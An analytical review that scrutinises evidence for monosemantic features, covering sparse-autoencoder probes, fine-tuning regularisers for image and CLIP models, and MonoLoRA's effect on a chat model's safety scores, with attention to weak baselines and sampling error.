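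Zhang and colleagues don't compare fine-tuning with their own linear probes. At 90% noise, a linear classifier on the frozen ordinary network reached 34.5%, against 28.3% for NCE fine-tuning and 15.3% for ordinary fine-tuning. Freezing the network, the simplest way to limit overfitting, therefore gained 19.2 points over ordinary fine-tuning without making any dimension more monosemantic. At 60% noise, NCE fine-tuning beat the frozen ordinary network by 57.6% to 54.9%, but NCE's gains are largest when nearly all labels are wrong, and there the frozen network does better.

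NCE made the dimensions purer, raising semantic consistency from 2.1% to 18.4% after fine-tuning on 20% of the data and from 3.4% to 20.6% with 20% label noise. These gains are weaker evidence about accuracy than they would be for features learned without labels, because fine-tuning rewards the network for separating the same classes that the measure counts. A loss that classifies better could score higher for that reason alone. Features that are never exactly zero would score 1%, so the features trained without NCE, which scored 2.1% and 3.4%, probably had some zeros. This suggests that they came from the backbone and not from a projector.

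### The regularisers that nobody compared

Lower training accuracy together with higher validation accuracy is what a regulariser produces. At 10% of the data, the difference between the two accuracies was 39.3 points with the ordinary loss and 30.7 with NCE. This makes it unlikely that NCE helped merely by fitting the training set better. It doesn't show that purer dimensions caused the improvement, because methods that have nothing to do with concepts can produce the same pattern:

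- *Weight decay* shrinks all the network's weights a little at each step, much like an L2 penalty. For linear classifiers on noisy labels, Wang and Zhang gained between 8 and 36 points just by tuning such a penalty.
- *Dropout* sets randomly chosen activations to zero during training, so that the classifier can't rely on particular combinations. NCE also sets activations to zero, but the network learns which ones.
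- *Early stopping* ends training when accuracy on held-out examples begins to fall. Networks usually learn patterns that many examples share before they memorise individual errors, so 100 epochs with 80% wrong labels may be far too many.

Zhang and colleagues did not compare NCE with any of these. For fine-tuning, they mention only default settings and do not report tuning the weight decay or number of epochs.

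When Wang and colleagues trained networks from scratch, NCE learned about twice as fast as the ordinary loss over the first 40 epochs. This suggests that NCE doesn't regularise by slowing training, which would resemble early stopping. The restriction on features or weights is a more likely source of the regularisation, but this result doesn't show whether purity or sparsity is responsible.

### Training directly for a monosemanticity score

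Another way to test the claim is to reward monosemanticity explicitly. Nasiri-Sarvi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *MonoLoss*, turned MonoScore, the similarity-based measure that Pach and colleagues introduced, into a training objective. For one neuron, let *a*_n be its activation on image *n*, rescaled so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1, and let *s*_nm be the similarity of images *n* and *m* according to a separate network. The score is

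MonoScore = Σ *a*_n *a*_m *s*_nm / Σ *a*_n *a*_m

where both sums run over all pairs of images. Suppose a neuron has activations of 1 and 0.8 on two dogs, 0.1 on a violin and 0 on everything else. If the dogs have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.2 to the violin, the score is (0.72 + 0.02 + 0.016)/(0.8 + 0.1 + 0.08) = 0.77. If the violin's activation rises to 0.8, the score falls to 0.45.

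Going through every pair is too slow for training, so Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues rewrite the score in a form that needs only one pass through the images. If *h*_n is the separate network's representation of image *n*, scaled to length 1, the numerator equals ½(‖Σ *a*_n *h*_n‖² − Σ *a*_n²). A similar formula gives the denominator. For 65,536 images, this cut the time from 1,516 seconds to 1.2. MonoLoss is 1 minus the average score of the active neurons in a batch, and training adds it to the ordinary loss with weight λ.

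They fine-tuned two pretrained networks on ImageNet-1K, which has 1,000 classes, and on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. One was ResNet-50 and the other was the image half of CLIP, a pair of networks trained to match images with captions. They tried four values of λ:

| Accuracy (%) | Without MonoLoss | Worst λ | Best λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-1K | 80.34 | 80.25 | 80.93 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 98.26 | 98.37 | 98.43 |
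| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 88.05 | 88.12 | 88.29 |
| CLIP, ImageNet-1K | 78.45 | 78.34 | 78.52 |
| CLIP, CIFAR-10 | 98.09 | 98.00 | 98.20 |
| CLIP, CIFAR-100 | 88.04 | 88.32 | 88.47 |

The gains at the best λ are between 0.07 and 0.59 percentage points. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues report no repeated runs, and choosing the best of four λ values favours MonoLoss. On CIFAR-10, the best gains are 17 and 11 more correctly classified photographs out of 10,000 in the test set. The largest gain was for ResNet-50 on ImageNet-1K, but the other three λ values gave slightly lower accuracy than the baseline.

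These experiments trained networks on the full datasets, with about 1,280 photographs per class on ImageNet-1K and 500 on CIFAR-100, and none used wrong labels. The results are therefore comparable only to the full-data column for NCE, where the gain was also about half a point. They aren't evidence for or against the larger gains with scarce or wrong labels.

Two things other than monosemanticity could also explain any gain. First, MonoLoss gets its similarities from a frozen copy of CLIP, so ResNet-50 receives information from a network trained on far more images, which could improve accuracy even if monosemanticity were irrelevant. Second, Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues inserted an extra linear layer before the classifier because applying MonoLoss directly to the networks' last layer caused overfitting, and they don't specify whether the baseline had this layer too. Their fine-tuning experiments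 compare MonoLoss only with plain cross-entropy.

MonoLoss seems to make features more monosemantic. In sparse autoencoders, it raised class purity (essentially semantic consistency) in all 12 combinations of image network and autoencoder, in one case from 15% to 72%. For the fine-tuned networks, the evidence consists of example images. In ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 without MonoLoss, one of the highest-scoring neurons was active on 2,837 images of many kinds. With MonoLoss, the neuron at the same rank was active on 73 images, and the examples shown are all horses.

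### Restricting changes to an autoencoder's features

The comparison with concept-blind regularisers comes from *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (Morelli, Uselis and colleagues, 2026). CLIP can classify photographs without further training by comparing them with captions such as "a photo of a dog". Fine-tuning makes it more accurate on the new training data but often less accurate on other kinds of pictures, such as sketches. The paper's method, SAE-FT, is meant to prevent this loss of accuracy by letting the network change how strongly it uses its existing concepts while discouraging new ones.

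They first train an SAE on the original network's representations, with 2,048 units of which 16 are active per image, and then freeze it. During fine-tuning, they pass each image through both the original and the current network. If Δ*r* is the difference between the two representations and Δ*s* the difference between their SAE codes, the first penalty is

‖Δ*r* − *W*_dec Δ*s*‖²

which is zero when the SAE's features fully account for the change. The second penalty is the average activation of units that were inactive for that image in the original network. Changing the strength of an already active unit costs nothing under this second penalty. In one example, the original network mistook a pirate ship for a schooner. Fine-tuning strengthened the "pirate ship" unit and weakened the "schooner" unit without switching it off.

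Morelli and colleagues also tested penalties that don't use an SAE. The simplest is ‖Δ*r*‖², which, unlike SAE-FT, penalizes changes to the representation equally in every direction. Another sums the absolute change in each dimension. The third uses PCA to keep changes within the 16 directions in which the original representations vary most.

| Accuracy (%) | ImageNet | Average of four shifted test sets | Textures |
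|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 68.3 | 59.5 | – |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.3 | 59.1 | 77.8 |
| Absolute-change penalty | 82.8 | 64.3 | – |
| PCA penalty | 82.6 | 64.5 | – |
| Squared-change penalty | 82.8 | 64.5 | 79.0 |
| SAE-FT | 82.9 | 64.6 | 79.2 |

On the shifted test sets, SAE-FT beat ordinary fine-tuning by 5.5 points, and the squared-change penalty beat it by 5.4. Morelli and colleagues describe SAE-FT's gains over directly limiting change as marginal. If they had compared SAE-FT only with ordinary fine-tuning, as Zhang and colleagues did with NCE, the whole 5.5 points would have looked like a benefit of using meaningful features.

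The texture dataset comes closest to a test with scarce labels. It has 5,640 photographs in 47 categories, or 120 per category including the test photographs, so its training set is smaller than the smallest subset in the NCE experiment. SAE-FT gained 1.4 points over ordinary fine-tuning. The squared-change penalty again achieved most of that gain, falling 0.2 points short of SAE-FT, or about four photographs in the standard test set of 1,880. Morelli and colleagues didn't test wrong labels.

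SAE-FT's small lead on the shifted test sets also depends on how many units the autoencoder has and how many are active per image. Halving or doubling either number lowered the average to between 60.7% and 62.4%, below all three simpler penalties. The penalty strengths weren't retuned for these versions, so some of the drop may be avoidable.

The strongest evidence for SAE-FT comes from iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras. On cameras not in the training data, SAE-FT scored 38.1 on a scale that gives every species equal weight, compared with 34.7 for the squared-change penalty and 35.6 for ordinary fine-tuning. The original CLIP scored only 11.0, so the network had to change a lot, and a penalty on all change may have held it back. SAE-FT's score had a standard deviation of 1.6 points over three runs. If the squared-change result came from a single run with the same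 variability, the 3.4-point difference is a little under two standard errors. A weaker squared-change penalty might also have narrowed the difference, but Morelli and colleagues report only one result for that penalty on this dataset.

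## Probing language models with sparse features when data are poor

The image experiments don't show whether monosemantic features would still help against well-tuned baselines. Researchers working on language models have tested this more thoroughly by comparing classifiers trained on SAE codes with classifiers trained on the original representation. The largest study covered 113 tasks and found no average benefit from the codes when labels were scarce, unbalanced or wrong. A few smaller studies found a benefit, mostly against baselines that make poor use of the original representation. All of these studies added an SAE to a model that was already trained, so their results are more relevant to the SAE's gain with mislabelled photographs than to NCL's.

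### How an SAE probe works

A probe predicts a property of a text, such as whether an email is spam, from a language model's representation of it. An SAE probe uses the SAE's code instead. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, built theirs in four steps:

1. Run the text through the frozen language model and record the representation at the last token (a word or part of a word).
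2. Pass it through a frozen SAE, which other researchers had trained on general text, to get a code with between 16,000 and a million units.
3. Compute each unit's average over the positive training examples (spam) and over the negative ones, and keep the *k* units whose two averages differ most.
4. Train logistic regression with an L1 penalty on those *k* units.

The third step can pick poor units because it ignores how much each unit varies. Suppose a unit has the values 4 and 6 on two spam emails and 0 and 1 on two ordinary ones. Its averages differ by 4.5, and a threshold of 2 separates the emails. Another unit has the values 50 and 60 on the spam emails and 45 and 52 on the ordinary ones. Its averages differ by 6.5, so it ranks higher, but no threshold separates the emails. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) point out this weakness in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive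 Examples*. They add that rescaling the units helped Kantamneni and colleagues only when *k* was below 32.

### Why a sparse code could need fewer examples

Suppose that one unit in a code of 16,384 is active on every positive example and on no negative one. An irrelevant unit that is active at random with probability *p* shows the same pattern on *n* examples, half of them positive, with probability

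(*p*(1 − *p*))^(*n*/2) ≤ 2^(−*n*)

Since 16,384 is 2¹⁴, the expected number of irrelevant units that fit all the labels is at most 2^(14−*n*). For 20 examples, this bound is 1/64, so 20 examples are usually enough to find the right unit. A code with a million units (2²⁰) needs six more examples for the same bound. The number of examples needed therefore grows logarithmically with the number of units, as Ng proved for logistic regression with an L1 penalty. The original representation has 3,584 dimensions in the model that Kantamneni and colleagues mainly used. A linear classifier on it can fit 20 examples perfectly in infinitely many ways, most of which don't generalise.

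The advantage shrinks quickly if the property depends on many units. There are about 2¹⁸⁰ ways to choose 16 units out of 16,384, and a yes-or-no label carries at most one bit, so identifying the right 16 could take 180 examples or more. If no small group of units captures the property, the argument doesn't apply. With a well-chosen L2 penalty, the original representation may also need far fewer examples than in the worst case.

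### The test on 113 tasks

Kantamneni and colleagues collected yes-or-no tasks that varied widely in difficulty, from spotting the phrase "living room" to telling whether a headline ran on the front page. They mainly used the language model Gemma-2-9B and repeated the core experiments on Llama-3.1-8B. They scored probes by AUC, the probability that a probe gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect probe has an AUC of 1.

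They trained five kinds of classifier on the original representation: logistic regression with an L2 penalty, logistic regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks. For each, they tried ten settings and kept the one with the best validation score. Zhang and colleagues report no such search for their image classifiers.

With several SAE probes and 113 tasks, some SAE probes would beat the baselines by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore simulated a user who must choose a method before seeing the test data. For each task, they picked the baseline with the highest validation AUC and recorded its test AUC. They then added the SAE probes to the candidates and repeated the process. For example, if the best baseline scores 0.90 in validation and 0.89 on the test, and an SAE probe scores 0.91 and 0.87, the user switches to the SAE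 probe and loses 0.02 in test AUC. They call this method the "quiver of arrows" because it treats each probing method as an arrow and measures the benefit of adding more to the quiver.

| Condition | What varied | Comparison | Average effect of SAE probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful data | – | Quiver | Slight loss |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Quiver | No gain |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | Quiver | No gain |
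| Label noise | 0% to 50% of labels flipped | One SAE probe against logistic regression | No gain |
| Distribution shift | Eight altered test sets | One SAE probe against logistic regression | Often a loss |

Adding SAE probes didn't raise the average test AUC at any of the 20 training sizes, including the smallest. But the smallest sizes are a weaker test of the counting argument than they seem, because several methods often tied with perfect validation scores. The procedure broke ties in favour of SAE probes, preferring the smallest code and then the largest *k*. It therefore chose a probe with 128 units over one with 16, although the counting argument favours probes with few units.

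Tyagi and Heimersheim found a way to compensate for scarce data that doesn't require sparse features. They had between one and ten examples of spam but 1,750 ordinary emails. Training on all the ordinary emails, rather than a number equal to the spam examples, raised the AUC of their five best probes by 0.045 on average. They also had a language model write more spam. SAE probes kept improving even when there were 10 or 20 times the original number of spam examples, while the average probe got worse, apparently because it overfitted to the language model's style. This slightly favours sparse codes, but it comes from a single spam dataset.

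SAE probes had better validation scores more often when one class was rare, but the test scores didn't improve. The training and test data had the same class imbalance, so the experiment doesn't cover situations where a class is rare in training but more common in use.

**Label noise.** In a task with two classes, flipping 45% of the labels shrinks the distance between the class averages to 1 − 2 × 0.45 = 0.10 of its original size. This is close to the factor of 0.091 for 90% noise with 100 classes, so the test included noise about as severe as in the image experiments. Kantamneni and colleagues dropped the quiver here because the validation labels were wrong too. Random flips preserve the expected ranking of the methods, but at 45% noise they shrink differences in AUC to a tenth of their size, too small to detect with a few hundred validation examples. Instead, they compared logistic regression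 with an SAE probe that used 128 units from the smallest code. The SAE probe did better on many individual tasks, but not on average, and it performed poorly as the noise increased.

Kantamneni and Engels's preliminary results showed that SAE probes were more robust to wrong labels. A few months later, their *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* (2025) called the updated findings "substantially more negative". The preliminary version used a code with a million units, an L2 penalty and about half as many tasks, so it is unclear which change removed the advantage.

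Kantamneni and colleagues tested distribution shift with altered test sets, including some that translated the text or replaced historical figures with fictional characters. For the "living room" task, one unit had an AUC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 after translation into French, because it didn't respond to the French phrase at all. The unit was monosemantic, but for a narrower concept than the task required. Removing units that looked irrelevant improved two of the three probes examined, by 0.02 and 0.05, but these gains were much smaller than the losses from the shift.

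### A dataset with real labelling errors

One of the 113 datasets, which contains sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, has many labels that look wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues used three large language models to label 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority label differed from the original for a quarter of them. They then trained probes on the original labels and tested them on other sentences against the language models' labels.

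On the sentences with disputed labels, a single SAE unit was the most accurate, followed by the probe with 128 units, with logistic regression well behind. Over all the sentences, the three were about equally accurate, so despite its apparent robustness to wrong labels, the single unit must have done worse than logistic regression where the labels were right. The label errors probably weren't random. If the annotators consistently accepted certain odd constructions, logistic regression could learn that pattern from the training data and repeat it on new sentences, whereas a single unit has almost no capacity to do so.

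### Anthropic's positive result

A few months before Kantamneni and colleagues published their tests, Anthropic had reported an advantage for SAE features. In work they described as preliminary, *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (2024), Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise prompts about biological weapons. On artificial prompts like those in the training set, SAE features did about as well as the original representation or slightly better. On prompts translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or converted into a computer encoding, the AUC was 0.96 with SAE features and 0.90 without. On prompts written by people, the original representation did slightly better.

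The advantage depended on how they combined the tokens of a prompt. They took the highest value that each unit, and each dimension of the original representation, reached anywhere in the prompt. This makes sense for a unit that responds to one concept, such as dangerous pathogens, but if a dimension mixes many concepts, its highest value may come from an unrelated part of the prompt.

Kantamneni and colleagues repeated the comparison on 60 of their tasks with a better baseline, an attention probe that learns which tokens matter and applies a linear classifier to a weighted average of their representations. SAE probes that used only the last token beat the baselines 2.2% of the time. SAE probes that used each unit's highest value over the whole prompt beat last-token baselines 19.6% of the time, but only 8.7% of the time once the baselines included the attention probe.

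In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) found that a similar difference in baselines helps explain another positive result (Gallifant and colleagues, 2025). Lamsiyah and colleagues warn against attributing the whole disagreement to baselines, since the studies also differ in models, data and classifiers.

Two other findings by Bricken and colleagues help explain when concept-aligned dimensions matter. Decision trees, which split the data on one dimension at a time, did better with SAE features than with the original representation, although they did worse than logistic regression. This would be expected if alignment helps only classifiers that treat dimensions separately. The researchers also trained a classifier on the residual, the part of the representation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. It did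 about as well as the classifiers trained on the SAE features or the full representation, so the information about biological weapons was not confined to the SAE's features.

### Google DeepMind's negative result

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAE probes recognise harmful requests in unfamiliar forms. They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts, some with text added to trick a chat model into complying. The 3,850 test prompts came from other datasets and used different tricks. The researchers expected a probe with few units to generalise better by ignoring accidental patterns in the training data.

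A linear probe on the original representation had an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation prompts and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. No single SAE unit could fit even the training set. Probes with about 20 units could, but they did worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the SAE further on conversations closed only about half of that gap.

Part of the problem was that the SAE discarded useful information. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the representation instead of the original, its AUC was 0.002 lower on familiar prompts and 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones. They also suggest that "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would offer little advantage.

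The team reduced its work on SAEs partly because of this result. It is limited evidence about poor data, because the training set was large and correctly labelled, and the baseline was so close to perfect that no method could have noticeably beaten it. Smith and colleagues also used SAE units to clean the data, after noticing that only the harmless prompts contained questions. The cleaning probably made the linear probe more robust as well.

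### Newer autoencoders

Better SAEs could in principle reverse these results. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs gave slightly better probes, but the trend wasn't statistically significant. Codes with more active units and probes with larger *k* also worked better, which is the opposite of what we would expect if sparsity itself made probes more accurate.

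Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026), in *Shaped SAEs*, tested a new SAE that applies a learned transformation to the representation before encoding it. They used the same collection of tasks, with two smaller language models. The new SAE beat earlier ones on another benchmark, but they call its gains on these tasks "marginal". Such gains don't justify their claim that improved SAEs, including their own, "have addressed these objections" to SAE probes.

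Newer SAEs can still pick up accidental patterns. *When Benchmarks Lie*, a 2026 study of classifiers for malicious prompts that included Google's more recent Gemma Scope 2 autoencoders, reports that SAE features are also vulnerable to shortcuts that work only on particular datasets.

A successful SAE probe wouldn't prove that learned concepts were responsible. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with some weights fixed at random values or kept close to them. These SAEs scored 0.69 on a standard probing test, compared with 0.72 for fully trained ones, so most of the performance didn't depend on learning all the weights freely.

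### A positive result from a working product

Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) provides the strongest recent evidence for SAE probes. The interpretability company built a system to find names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to an online retailer's AI agent. For privacy reasons, it trained the probes on artificial English and Japanese messages. On real messages, SAE probes found more of the personal details than probes on the original representation, including extensively tuned attention probes.

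For this comparison, Goodfire tried three kinds of classifier and used the best one for each type of feature, which was a random forest for the SAE code and boosted decision trees for the original representation. A weak baseline is therefore unlikely to explain the SAE code's advantage. The advantage may depend on the task, however. The probes labeled individual tokens instead of whole prompts, and much of the text was in Japanese, which the underlying model handles less well. When Goodfire trained and tested only on artificial English messages, the original representation did better.

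SAE probes also generally did better when Goodfire mislabelled between 1% and 50% of the personal details, even in English. But this comparison used random forests for both types of feature, except for the original representation in Japanese. Random forests consist of decision trees, so they favour dimensions that are individually useful. Goodfire had already found that boosted trees worked better on the original representation. The errors also only mixed up kinds of personal detail, such as labelling a name as an address, and never marked ordinary words as personal details.

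### Two readings of the image results

The SAE's 11.2-point gain on mislabelled ImageNet-100 photographs may have come from a weak baseline. The language studies also trained SAEs on finished networks, and Kantamneni and colleagues tested noise of similar severity. Their classifiers used an L1 penalty, so they should have benefited more from aligned dimensions. The most obvious difference is that Kantamneni and colleagues tuned the baseline, and Wang and Zhang's results show how much accuracy an L2 penalty can recover on image features.

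The other possible explanation is that the photographs suited sparse codes better. Zhang and colleagues pretrained each network on the same dataset that it later had to classify, so a few units may have captured much of what distinguished the classes. The SAEs for language models had to cover all kinds of text, and some tasks probably had no matching units. Bricken and colleagues improved most of their results by training the SAE on extra biology text. The language tests may also have favoured the baselines, because Kantamneni and colleagues used the layer where the baselines worked best. A reader commenting on *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* argued that a concept might have its own unit at another layer, while a classifier on the full representation can rely on many weak clues at any layer. One of the researchers agreed in principle but expected the effect to be small.

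The first reading of the SAE's gain is more credible, because tuning could plausibly account for all 11.2 points and the second reading relies on differences that nobody has tested. The language results are much weaker evidence about NCL, because NCL changes the network itself during pretraining and none of these language studies trained a model that way.

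## Low-rank fine-tuning of language models with sparse updates

MonoLoRA builds sparsity into the training of a language model by adding ReLUs inside the update of LoRA, the low-rank fine-tuning method. Zhang and colleagues modelled it on NCE, the non-negative loss they used for images. They report that a chat model fine-tuned with MonoLoRA did better at its new task and gave less harmful answers than one fine-tuned with ordinary LoRA. But only one of their four safety comparisons shows a large difference, they report no repeated training runs, and they didn't check whether any feature became more monosemantic.

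### Three ReLUs in the update

In the notation of Zhang and colleagues, which swaps the usual letters so that *B* comes first, a LoRA layer with fixed weights *W*₀ and input *x* computes

*y* = *W*₀*x* + *ABx*

In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the model they used, *x* has 4,096 numbers. At rank 8, *B* compresses them to 8 and *A* expands these to 4,096 again. MonoLoRA computes

*y* = *W*₀*x* + σ(*A*σ(*B*σ(*x*)))

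where σ is a ReLU. Step by step, the update works as follows:

1. Replace the negative numbers in *x* with zero.
2. Multiply by *B*, which gives 8 numbers.
3. Replace the negative ones with zero.
4. Multiply by *A*, which gives 4,096 numbers.
5. Replace the negative ones with zero and add the result to *W*₀*x*.

In a rank-1 example, the input is (2, −1), *B* is (1, 1), and *A* multiplies its single input by 3 for the first output and by −2 for the second. LoRA computes 2 − 1 = 1 and adds (3, −2) to the layer's output. MonoLoRA replaces the −1 with 0, computes 2 + 0 = 2 and expands it to (6, −4). It then replaces the −4 with 0 and adds (6, 0), which leaves the layer's second output unchanged.

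Both methods train 65,536 numbers per weight matrix, so MonoLoRA has no advantage in size. Zhang and colleagues applied them to the matrices that produce the queries and values in each layer. A token's query determines how much weight other tokens get, and the values hold the information that the layer averages using those weights.

### Consequences of the ReLUs

MonoLoRA ends with a ReLU, so it can raise the numbers in a query or value vector but never lower them. This limits training only partly. Later matrices have both positive and negative weights, so raising a value number can still lower numbers further on. Raising a query number also reduces the attention weight of any token whose key (the vector compared with the query) is negative in that dimension.

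A more serious limit is that MonoLoRA can at best make the update monosemantic, not the model's queries or values. It adds the sparse update to *W*₀*x*, which is as dense and polysemantic as before, so the sum is also dense.

MonoLoRA also requires extra computation whenever the model runs, which LoRA can avoid. After training with LoRA, engineers can add *AB* to *W*₀ once and run the model at its original speed. No matrix can replace MonoLoRA's update, because a matrix that maps *x* to some output maps −*x* to the negative of that output, whereas MonoLoRA's update is non-negative for both.

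Finally, the update no longer has low rank in the usual sense. Suppose the rank is 2 and *A* has the rows (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (1, 1). The inner numbers (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) then produce the outputs (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 2), which span three dimensions, whereas they would span only two without the last ReLU.

### The missing initialisation

Fine-tuning with LoRA normally starts from the unchanged model, because one of the two matrices starts at zero. *Why LoRA Resists Label Noise* (Steele, 2026), for example, uses random values for the first matrix and zeros for the second. With MonoLoRA, starting either matrix at zero would prevent all learning. If *A* is zero, the last ReLU receives only zeros. Standard software treats the slope of a ReLU at zero as zero, so no gradient reaches *A* or *B*, and neither changes. Starting with *B* at zero has the same result.

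Since their MonoLoRA models did learn, Zhang and colleagues must have done something else. They may have given both matrices small random values, which would have slightly altered the model before training by raising about half of its query and value numbers at random. Or they may have computed gradients from GELU, as Wang and colleagues did for NCL. GELU has a slope of 0.5 at zero, so the usual initialisation would work.

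The paper doesn't specify how MonoLoRA was initialised, though its appendix gives the rank, a scaling factor of 4, a dropout rate of 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.0001. The formula for MonoLoRA appears in the preprint but not in the conference version, and the instructions in Zhang and colleagues' code repository cover only the image experiments. Anyone repeating the experiment has to write MonoLoRA from the formula and guess the initialisation.

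### The experiment with Llama 2

Fine-tuning often weakens a model's safety training, even when the new data are harmless. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat, which has safety training, on 5,000 examples from each of two datasets. SST-2 consists of sentences from film reviews, which the model had to label "positive" or "negative". Dolly consists of general instructions with answers written by people. Training ran for 20 epochs on SST-2 (6,250 steps at a batch size of 16) and one epoch on Dolly (1,250 steps at a batch size of 4).

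They then gave the models prompts from BeaverTails, a collection of questions that invite harmful answers, and used two other models to judge the responses. ShieldGemma-9B scored them for dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexual content, and Beavertails-7B gave a single score. For Dolly, the task score is ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the reference answer's wording appears in the same order in the model's answer.

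| | ShieldGemma average (lower is better) | BeaverTails score (lower is better) | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 4.83 | 20.9 | 88.65 (SST-2), 10.21 (Dolly) |
| SST-2, LoRA | 7.90 | 20.6 | 92.78 |
| SST-2, MonoLoRA | 3.53 | 20.0 | 94.84 |
| Dolly, LoRA | 6.12 | 23.8 | 14.08 |
| Dolly, MonoLoRA | 6.04 | 22.6 | 14.48 |

The evidence that MonoLoRA makes fine-tuning safer comes almost entirely from the ShieldGemma scores after fine-tuning on SST-2. LoRA's score was more than twice MonoLoRA's (lower is better), and MonoLoRA was better in all four categories. After fine-tuning on Dolly, the average scores differed by 0.08, and MonoLoRA was marginally worse for harassment.

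The two judges' scores conflict on whether LoRA did any damage on SST-2. The ShieldGemma harm score rose from 4.83 to 7.90, but the BeaverTails score fell slightly, from 20.9 to 20.6. Such disagreements can arise because judges measure different things. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes two fine-tuned models that both counted as having fulfilled a request for hate speech, although one answer was essentially harmless and the other highly toxic.

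MonoLoRA also made the model safer than it had been before fine-tuning (3.53 against 4.83), which is odd because a method that merely preserves safety training should at best leave the score unchanged. One possible reason is the SST-2 prompt's instruction to respond only with "positive" or "negative". If the MonoLoRA model responded to other questions the same way, it would give many one-word answers, which are harmless but useless. Zhang and colleagues don't report the length or helpfulness of the answers. They tested general knowledge with MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, but only after fine-tuning on Dolly, where the LoRA and MonoLoRA models had the same scores to two decimal places in every subject group.

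### What the share of zeros measures

Zhang and colleagues counted zeros among the update's intermediate activations as an indirect measure of monosemanticity. After training on SST-2, 36.7% of MonoLoRA's activations were zero on SST-2 sentences and 45.5% were zero on BeaverTails prompts. After training on Dolly, the figures were 40.0% and 38.7%. LoRA had no zero activations.

These numbers show little more than that MonoLoRA contains ReLUs. If *A* and *B* held random values, positive and negative equally often, a ReLU would turn about half its inputs into zeros. All four figures are below 50%, so an untrained MonoLoRA would have scored as more "monosemantic" than the trained ones. By comparison, NCL networks for images had about 90% zeros.

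The ReLUs do make monosemantic units possible inside the update. In ordinary LoRA, the eight inner numbers have no preferred directions, because inserting any invertible matrix *R* and its inverse changes them but not the update: (*AR*⁻¹)(*RB*) = *AB*. A ReLU between the matrices removes this freedom, much as it removes the freedom to rotate features in NCL. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers with two adapted matrices each, which gives only 512 such units, so inspecting all of them would be feasible.

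The zeros might still protect safety training even if they have no connection to concepts. Where the update is zero, the layer's output is the same as the original model's for the same input. An update that was zero on harmful prompts would therefore leave the model's refusals unchanged. The results fit this idea loosely. After fine-tuning on SST-2, the update had more zeros on harmful prompts than on film reviews, and ShieldGemma's harm score was low. After Dolly, it had slightly fewer zeros on harmful prompts than on the task, and there was no clear benefit. But even after SST-2, more than half of the activations were nonzero on harmful prompts, and two models are too few to establish a pattern.

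### Sampling error in the scores

The SST-2 accuracies reveal how many test sentences there were. Zhang and colleagues mention 1,000 samples for inference, but 88.65%, 92.78% and 94.84% match 773, 809 and 827 correct answers out of 872, the size of the standard SST-2 validation set. MonoLoRA thus got 18 more sentences right than LoRA. If the two models had been tested on separate sets of 872 sentences, the standard error of the difference would be

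√(0.928 × 0.072/872 + 0.948 × 0.052/872) = 0.0115

or 1.15 points. The gap of 2.06 points is 1.8 standard errors, slightly less than the usual threshold of 2.

Both models classified the same sentences, though, so a paired test is more appropriate and could give a stronger result. LoRA made 63 errors and MonoLoRA made 45, but the published figures don't show how many they shared. If they shared none, the difference of 18 would be 18/√108 = 1.7 standard errors. If they shared 30, MonoLoRA alone was right on 33 sentences and LoRA alone on 15, and the difference would be 18/√48 = 2.6 standard errors.

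The BeaverTails gaps of 0.6 and 1.2 points correspond to 6 and 12 responses out of 1,000. If we treat the samples as independent, the standard errors of the gaps are about 1.8 and 1.9 points, so the gaps are 0.3 and 0.6 standard errors. A paired test might raise these figures somewhat, but as they stand they are no evidence of a difference.

By contrast, the choice of prompts can't explain the large ShieldGemma gap after SST-2. Category scores such as 8.48 are probably average probabilities of harm, because percentages of 1,000 responses would have only one decimal place. A quantity between 0 and 1 with average *m* has a variance of at most *m*(1 − *m*), so with 1,000 prompts the standard error of the difference is at most 1.03 points. The gap of 4.37 points is at least 4.2 standard errors.

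### Variation between training runs

Sampling error covers only the choice of test examples. Retraining the same model with another random seed, which changes the starting values and the order of the examples, also changes its scores. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B with LoRA on Dolly and on a similar dataset, five times each with different seeds, and tested each model on 440 unsafe requests. The gap was largest for Llama-3.2-1B after four epochs on Dolly, which fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another. Some of this spread came from randomness in generating the answers, since repeated tests of a single model also gave different scores.

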